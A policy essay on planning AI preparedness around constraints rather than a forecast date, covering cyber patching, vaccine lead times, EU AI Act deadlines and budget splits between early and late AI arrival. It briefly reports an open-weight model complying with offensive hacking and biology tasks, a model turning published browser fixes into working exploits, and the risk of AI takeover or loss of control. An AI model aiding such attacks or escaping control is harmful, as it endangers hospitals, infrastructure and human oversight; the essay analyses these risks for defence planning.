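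The real buffer may be longer or shorter than these averages. Companies usually test a model privately before releasing it, and defenders who hear the results early gain that time. But some attackers will steal a closed model or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which leaves hardly any buffer. Open models present attackers with fewer obstacles. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given.

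Toner suggests that companies gain time by delaying the open release of dangerous abilities, and that researchers get better at forecasting specific abilities. Suppose the defence takes nine months and the buffer is three. If developers held back open models for two extra months and defenders had four months' warning of the ability, defenders would have exactly the nine months they need. The ministry can arrange the warning more easily than the delay, since it has little influence over when a Chinese company publishes its models.

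This kind of forecast is much more modest than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The ministry only has to notice that models are getting close to one ability, which its own testers can check.

### Cyber defence: installing the fix

AI has made it much faster to find software flaws and write fixes. The slowest step is now probably installing the fixes.

Suppose it takes 30 days to find a software flaw, 20 days to write a fix and 60 days for a hospital to test and install it. If AI cuts each of the first two steps to a day, the total falls from 110 days to 62, but the hospital still takes 60 days. During that time, attackers can use the published fix to locate the flaw.

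Epoch AI tested how quickly attackers could take advantage of this. In October its researchers gave GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each requiring a single click from the victim, for about $1,000 apiece. Firefox normally updates itself on most people's computers, but hospital scanners and power station control systems often can't update themselves, so they may stay exposed for much longer.

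The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users, and that they want organisations to prepare.

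Installing fixes faster carries a risk, because an update can itself do damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Jackson uses the case to show how one firm's mistake can spread through its customers.

More fixes mean more chances of such a failure. If a hospital installs 100 urgent fixes a year and one in a hundred breaks something important, it can expect one failure a year. If AI finds so many flaws that the hospital has to install 500, it can expect five.

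The hospital could install each fix on a twentieth of its machines, wait a day, and then do the rest. The remaining machines would be exposed for a day longer, but the hospital would catch most bad fixes while they affected only a few machines. It also needs a quick way to undo a fix, and the paper forms and backups from the earlier example. The forms and backups help after a failed fix as well as an attack, so the ministry should probably pay for them before it orders hospitals to install fixes faster.

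Defenders have real advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have for years been finding flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But those defenders were often software companies with security teams. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. In those places, a report listing 400 new flaws may be of little use because nobody has time to fix them.

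### Biological defence: making the vaccine

A biological attack requires physical steps as well as a design, and governments can regulate those steps now. For example, they can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or track who buys dangerous materials. Such rules work against any would-be attacker, whether or not they use AI.

If an attack succeeds anyway, the slowest step is likely to be developing, making and distributing a vaccine or treatment. Fist, Burga and Hwang note in *Preparing for Launch* that the first fully approved mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 took nine months to develop, more than ten times faster than normal. That effort had enormous public funding and years of earlier research on the technique, and most of the world still waited many more months for doses.

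Nine months is three times the general buffer. A country can't design a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has made yet, so it can only prepare what doesn't depend on the pathogen, such as spare factory capacity, rules for fast trials, and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. Until the vaccine is ready, the country has to slow the disease by other means.

Suppose an outbreak has ten cases when vaccine work begins, and cases double every two weeks. After nine months there would be over seven million cases. If stockpiled masks and better ventilation slowed the doubling to every four weeks, there would be about 8,600. This calculation ignores immunity and changes in behaviour. With the faster spread, detecting the outbreak early enough to start vaccine work four weeks sooner would mean a quarter as many cases by the time the vaccine was ready.

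This is good evidence for stockpiles and disease monitoring, which work whatever the pathogen and wherever it came from. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a RAND crisis exercise about an AI-assisted biological threat, also recommends that the US government develop better biological surveillance and early warning, along with ways of monitoring the spread of dangerous AI abilities.

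The buffer for some AI help with biology may already be over. In 2025, Toner judged that this buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind much newer closed models on biology tasks. The other obstacles to an attack remain, but a ministry still waiting for an official signal before buying masks is probably late.

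### When there is no recovery

Resilience helps only if people survive and are still able to recover. Paper forms and spare factories don't help against human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. A 1% chance of such a disaster each year adds up to an 18% chance over 20 years, however quickly the country recovers from everything else.

Supporters of resilience mostly accept this. Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less optimistic that adaptation would work against smarter-than-human AI systems that act against humans. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which national strategies are permissible at all. Leaders could then weigh their own country's advantage against other aims only when choosing among the permissible strategies. On that view, the ministry would rule out any policy with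 too high a chance of an unrecoverable disaster before asking how resilient the rest are.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can calculate that chance, and that governments could justify almost any restriction by pointing to a disaster with no upper limit on its harm. This is a fair objection to licences for every small developer, but a much weaker one to testing the few most powerful models before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor think could be useful anyway.

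Some damage falls short of extinction but is still hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass job losses that lead to political instability, which would be harder to repair than the initial job losses. A resilient government would need to act when the job losses begin, so preventing harm and recovering from it start to overlap.

### Attackers who adapt faster

An attacker can switch to a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to get approval, find the money and train staff. Toner also warns that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to adapt. If several such threats arrived within a couple of years, alongside economic upheaval and an international crisis, Toner would not expect adaptation to be enough.

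Giving defenders the best models first is part of the answer. Fist and colleagues stress that no law of economics makes defensive abilities keep pace with offensive ones, but they think governments can influence which come first by paying for defensive work early. They complain that AI safety researchers have given too little attention to defences that assume dangerous abilities will spread.

A better answer for the weakest organisations is to rely on defences that don't have to keep pace with attackers. A valve that an engineer can turn by hand isn't vulnerable to a cleverer model, and neither is a backup disconnected from the network. These defences are inefficient and dull, and managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to get rid of them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in another RAND crisis exercise, which involved attacks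 on computer systems, also wanted to prepare in advance. Their priorities included more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

### Who pays

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. A hospital director may object, because the company earns money from a model that makes attacks cheaper, while the hospital, which may not use AI at all, pays for the extra defences. Jackson compares national benefits and costs but deliberately leaves out how they are divided within a country, so even the best scenario in that comparison could make some people rich at the expense of others.

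Leaving each organisation to pay for its own protection also produces too little of it. Suppose 20 connected organisations each have a 5% chance of letting in an attack that spreads to all of them. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If one organisation spends enough to make itself completely safe, the chance falls only to 62%, so its director could reasonably decide against the spending. If all 20 halve their own risk, the chance falls to 40%. Jackson describes the same problem after September 11, when businesses hesitated to protect themselves because their neighbours might not.

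The ministry could solve this by setting a minimum standard and paying for organisations that can't afford to meet it. AI companies could contribute through a tax, which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest for supporting journalism and the arts, or through liability for damage their products foreseeably make possible. Either would mean giving up the claim that resilience costs AI companies nothing, but that seems a small loss, and a scheme with reliable funding is more likely to survive the next budget.

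### An excuse for weak prevention?

AI companies might welcome resilience because it lets them keep releasing dangerous models while everyone else prepares for the consequences. A government might like it because a promise to "build resilience" offends nobody and is hard to check.

Most of the work described here doesn't support using adaptation as a substitute for controls on AI itself. Bernardi and colleagues present the two as complements, much as countries build flood defences while also trying to cut emissions, and they recommend releasing powerful models in stages to give society more time. Toner supports short delays for the same purpose. Even a two-month delay can be valuable, but nearly all of its value depends on hospitals using the time to install fixes.

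The charge is more serious against Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to rely more on resilience. They admit that the US government has been slow to provide it, because it takes new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That may well be right in the long run, but a country that gives up restrictions now and takes ten years to improve its policymaking will have neither restrictions nor resilience until then.

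The ministry can guard against this by requiring itself to demonstrate resilience. For example, before it relaxes a restriction on the grounds that hospitals could cope with an attack, it could disconnect one department's computers for a weekend, with extra staff standing by, and count how many patients the department still treats.

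## What is gained and lost by planning around constraints instead of a date

A parliament that pays for these preparations will want to know when the ministry will finish them, but the ministry has so far avoided naming a year for AI's arrival. With a dated plan, it would pick that year and work backwards. Planning around constraints instead means finding what limits the country's readiness today, loosening that limit and moving on to the next.

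| | Dated plan | Constraint-based plan |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A forecast of the arrival year | Evidence of what limits readiness now, and lead times |
| Coordination | Easy, because everyone can work back from the same year | Harder, because each group has to know what the others are waiting for |
| Urgency | Strong near the date, weak long before it | Steadier, but easy to let slip |
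| Accountability | Anyone can see a missed date | Officials can report progress for years without finishing |
| If AI comes early | Some work has not even begun | The most limiting problems have had attention, but gaps remain |
| If AI comes late | The date passes and support may collapse | Capacity costs money to maintain while it waits |
| Typical failure | Planners extend the date and leave the obstacle in place | Planners work on the wrong constraint, or never finish |

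The ministry can estimate what it would pay to avoid relying on a date. If it plans the testing centre for transformative AI arriving in 2035, it would start work at the end of 2030 and open the centre at the end of 2034, four years later than if it started now. At 9 million saved per year of delay, the dated plan saves 36 million. But if dangerous systems first appear during those four years, the country suffers 300 million of damage that the centre would have averted.

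The dated plan is therefore better only if the chance of a first appearance in those years is below 12%. Interpolating Toby Ord's distribution gives about 18% for transformative AI, and dangerous systems could come sooner. A minister who picked 2028 would instead leave the centre out of the plan, because nobody can finish a four-year project by then.

### Europe chooses between a date and a condition

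The European Union recently had to choose between the two approaches for its AI Act. The act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, and these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies needed technical standards to show them how to comply. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the standards were late, and that some governments were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, also missed its February deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* calls this the second missed deadline.

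In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the date with a condition. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*, the rules would start six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other compliance tools were available. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives a final date of 2 December 2027 for the systems that the act lists by use, when the rules would start even if the standards were still missing.

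Two parliamentary committees rejected the condition in March 2026, by 101 votes to 9. They wanted companies to have predictable dates, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. They chose 2 December 2027 for the listed systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Negotiators then agreed on fixed dates, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

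The committees had a reasonable case for a fixed date, since a bank that must rebuild its credit-scoring system needs to know which year's budget will pay for it. But their date for the listed systems was the latest date the Commission's version allowed. That version would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready, a chance Parliament gave up in exchange for certainty.

A fixed date also doesn't ensure that the standards will be ready. If they are late again in 2027, the EU will have to enforce rules that companies don't know how to follow, or postpone them again. Applying the rules only once the standards were finished, with no final date, would have been worse, because any company that wanted to avoid the rules would have had a reason to keep the standards from being finished.

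### The case for a deadline

A deadline works best for a group too small to prepare for every possible future. Some people who work on AI governance argue that optimising over a whole probability distribution is too demanding for a single organisation, and that it should instead pick a year and aim to have solved its own part of the problem by then.

Suppose an organisation has six staff and two possible projects. A project on inspecting data centres needs four people for two years, and one on training officials needs four people for five years. If it puts three people on each, it may finish neither. It does better to choose one, set a date and finish it. The date also helps with smaller decisions, such as whether to hire a good candidate now or wait two years for an ideal one.

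An organisation can set a working deadline without predicting that transformative AI will arrive that year. If it finishes its data-centre work in 2028 and transformative AI arrives in 2040, it has 12 years to improve that work. The danger is that somebody will present the deadline to the public as a forecast, or as the last moment when action is worthwhile.

Climate policy offers a warning about deadlines. In 2018 the UN's climate science panel reported that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. Newspapers turned the early end of that range into a claim that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, and points to the youth climate movement. It also cites psychological research in which people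 short of time concentrated harder on the task at hand.

The same research found that people under time pressure neglect other things and borrow too much time from the future. Asayama and colleagues expect politicians to do the same by redefining the target, or by cooling the planet artificially while emissions continue. They also worry that people will judge policies only by whether they meet the date, and will stop believing climate scientists if the date passes without a sudden disaster. They don't measure how much trust people lose after a missed date.

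A deadline can pass and leave people unsure what to do next. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not fall after 2020. Three years later, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people were supposed to do now.

Ord expects the scenario *AI 2027* to cause similar trouble. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. In the comments on the essay, one reader argued that a year between 2028 and 2030 would have been more prudent. An *AI 2027* co-author replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that changing a nearly final draft would have been a lot of work. Forecasts have moved earlier since that exchange, so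 the scenario may embarrass its writers less than Ord feared.

A minister who needs one sentence for the public could say, as Ord suggests in the same discussion, that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is less memorable than a countdown, but it will still be true if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031.

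### Should effort go to early or late arrival?

A planner who doesn't name a year must still decide how much to spend on measures that work quickly and how much on those that take a decade. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for AI coming soon, while specialists already working on AI risk may focus on that case too much and neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results.

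In Ord's example, a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect on readers. Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A specialist whose best option is twice as good as the next one shouldn't abandon it over a 20% discount. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

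Ord also mentions long projects that worked, including AI governance, which was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples are encouraging, but they are a biased sample because people rarely write about fields that failed to grow.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, questions the usual argument for concentrating on early arrival, which is that each person's work would matter more because fewer people would have time to help and the danger would be greater. They reply that late arrival gives people more time to recruit, raise money and learn what works. Their community has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate, from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, would multiply its resources by two to six.

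They also ask what a rescue would be worth. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a small clique then seizes power, so the value of the work is:

value = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

They each estimated the second factor for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. A score of 1 means roughly that the future is certain to be close to the best possible.

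| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should work on the 2027 case instead only if they could cut the risk there by at least about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill). Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions usefully in a hurry, so they should focus on dates nearer 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should perhaps focus on dates nearer 2045.

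Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made their estimates on a different day. The score for 2045 is low mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think that would make the future worse, which many readers will dispute. The multiplication is more useful than the scores because it shows why greater danger doesn't automatically make work more valuable.

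The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord under the Forethought essay, agrees with a broad distribution but thinks most specialists should still concentrate on early arrival. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Measures are also easier to design for a world that still looks like today's. Above all, Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early.

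Another commenter denies that specialists are well prepared for early arrival. The commenter argues that too many people work on making AI safe and too few on delaying it, and that researchers studying AI's other problems rarely explain how anyone would solve them in time. The critics therefore disagree with Ord partly about the odds and partly about what specialists are doing now. Ord admits being unsure about specialists' current work, because nobody can see all of it.

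### Splitting a budget

A simple calculation shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 25%, and effort there counts three times as much as effort for late arrival. The weights are:

- early: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- late: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so the first million does more good than the tenth. If the planner spends a share x of the budget on early arrival, the aim is to maximise:

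0.75 ln(x) + 0.75 ln(1 − x)

The best split is where one more pound does equal good on either side, so 0.75/x = 0.75/(1 − x), and x is one half. With a probability p of early arrival and a multiplier w on effort there, the rule becomes:

x = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

| Chance of early arrival | Early effort counts half as much | Equally | 3 times | 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
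| 25% | 14% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 75% | 86% |

Each cell gives the share of the budget for early arrival. The shares range from 5% to 86%, so timelines still matter to a planner who has given up on naming a date. If "early" means within five years and effort on that case counts triple, Ord's 20% forecast gives a share of 43% and Greenblatt's 50% gives 75%, though their forecasts concern somewhat different milestones.

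A rough estimate of how much to spend on early arrival is good enough for most purposes, at least while returns are logarithmic. If an even split is right and the planner spends 75% on early arrival, the loss is equivalent to throwing away 13% of the budget. A near-total bet of 95% is much worse, equivalent to losing 56%.

The calculation also helps explain how people with identical forecasts can give opposite advice. Suppose everyone agrees that the field should divide its effort evenly, but it spends 75% on early arrival. An extra pound for late arrival would then do three times as much good as one for early arrival. If the field spends only 25% on early arrival, the advice reverses. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests analysing how the AI safety community now divides its effort. This could settle more of the argument than another forecast would.

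Greenblatt's point about usefulness in both cases could matter even more. With the weights that gave an even split, the best share for early arrival rises from 50% to 75% if a third of that spending also counts toward late arrival and nothing carries over the other way. If half carries over, the best share rises to 100%.

That assumes quick work can replace slow work, but whether it can depends on the measure. A security team that starts this year will still be useful in 2040, but no number of emergency plans can replace a treaty or a generation of trained inspectors. In the Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill make the related point that some work for late arrival has to start now. A planner therefore can't always deal with early arrival first and leave the rest until later.

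### Policies that pay off only if AI comes soon

In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists policies that would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040: independent testing, better monitoring of the economy, more chips and electricity (which could also bring AI sooner), and stronger security at AI companies. He worried that powerful systems might arrive at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that these measures would then almost certainly not be enough.

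The stronger measures could be harmful mistakes if AI came late. Extreme security would make life miserable for AI companies' staff and slow their work, and the companies might later abandon the security measures. Compulsory testing before release would add delay and provoke opposition of the kind California's SB 1047 met. Public demonstrations of how criminals could misuse AI might win attention, but they might also prompt someone to try it, and if the danger failed to appear, people would be slower to believe the next warning.

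Clark left the question open. He co-founded Anthropic, which would have to submit to compulsory testing, so he is not a neutral judge of the burden, but the problem is real. Giving a testing law an expiry date would partly address it.

Suppose compulsory testing gains the country 1,000 million if transformative AI arrives within three years, and otherwise costs 40 million a year and achieves nothing. If AI doesn't arrive by then, a law that stays in force for 20 years would waste 800 million, so it is worth passing only if the chance of arrival within three years is above 44%. A law that lapses after three years would waste 120 million, which lowers the threshold to 11%.

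Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, just under that threshold. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of automated AI research within two and a half years, which is well above it. Neither figure would justify the 20-year law. The shorter law gives parliament a date to review the evidence, though parliament has to be able to renew the law in time.

### Who needs a date?

A government can't rely on others to prepare for either early or late transformative AI. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Ord says governments should hedge against early AI while building institutions that may take many years to set up. A ministry has the resources to do both, and the allocation rule suits it fairly well, since each of its first few testers adds more than its hundredth.

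A large funder is in a similar position. It can pay for a quick project and a ten-year one without asking either group to believe in both. It also has to look at what other funders support, or it may pay for work that somebody has already funded.

A small organisation usually needs its own deadline, for the reason given in the six-person example. It can leave hedging across dates to its funder. If several such organisations all plan for 2028, the funder should pay the next one to plan for 2035.

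One person has even less reason to hedge, because a single career hardly changes the balance of the whole field, and should focus on where they can be useful. Delaney notes that people in AI companies and key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share the same forecast. For example, a 16-year-old can't join a company's security team in January but may be running an inspectorate in 2050.

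Some campaigners can ignore most forecasts. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a strong intervention shouldn't depend on every small change in forecasts, and that one that does is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. This is good advice for a group with a single demand, but less useful to a ministry that can fund only ten of forty possible projects. Even so, the ministry shouldn't redo its budget every time a forecaster moves a median estimate by six months.

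### Deadlines for removing constraints

The ministry can get much of the discipline of a deadline by setting dates for its own work rather than for AI. The critical path already requires Parliament to pass the law by June 2028 and the builders and recruiters to finish by June 2030 if the centre is to open that December. These dates come from lead times, so they don't change when a forecaster publishes a new median forecast.

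These dates also let parliament see early when something has gone wrong. In July, the European Commission drafted a two-month extension for some of the standards that manufacturers need under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The delay was small, but manufacturers could see it coming and ask what was causing it.

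A date for removing a constraint needs a named person with the responsibility and power to meet it, and a consequence if it is missed. The Commission missed its date for the high-risk guidance twice and just set another. The ministry could announce now that it will spend the first year's building money on outside testers who can work under existing contracts if parliament hasn't passed the law by June 2028. The country would then have some testing while the argument about the law continued.
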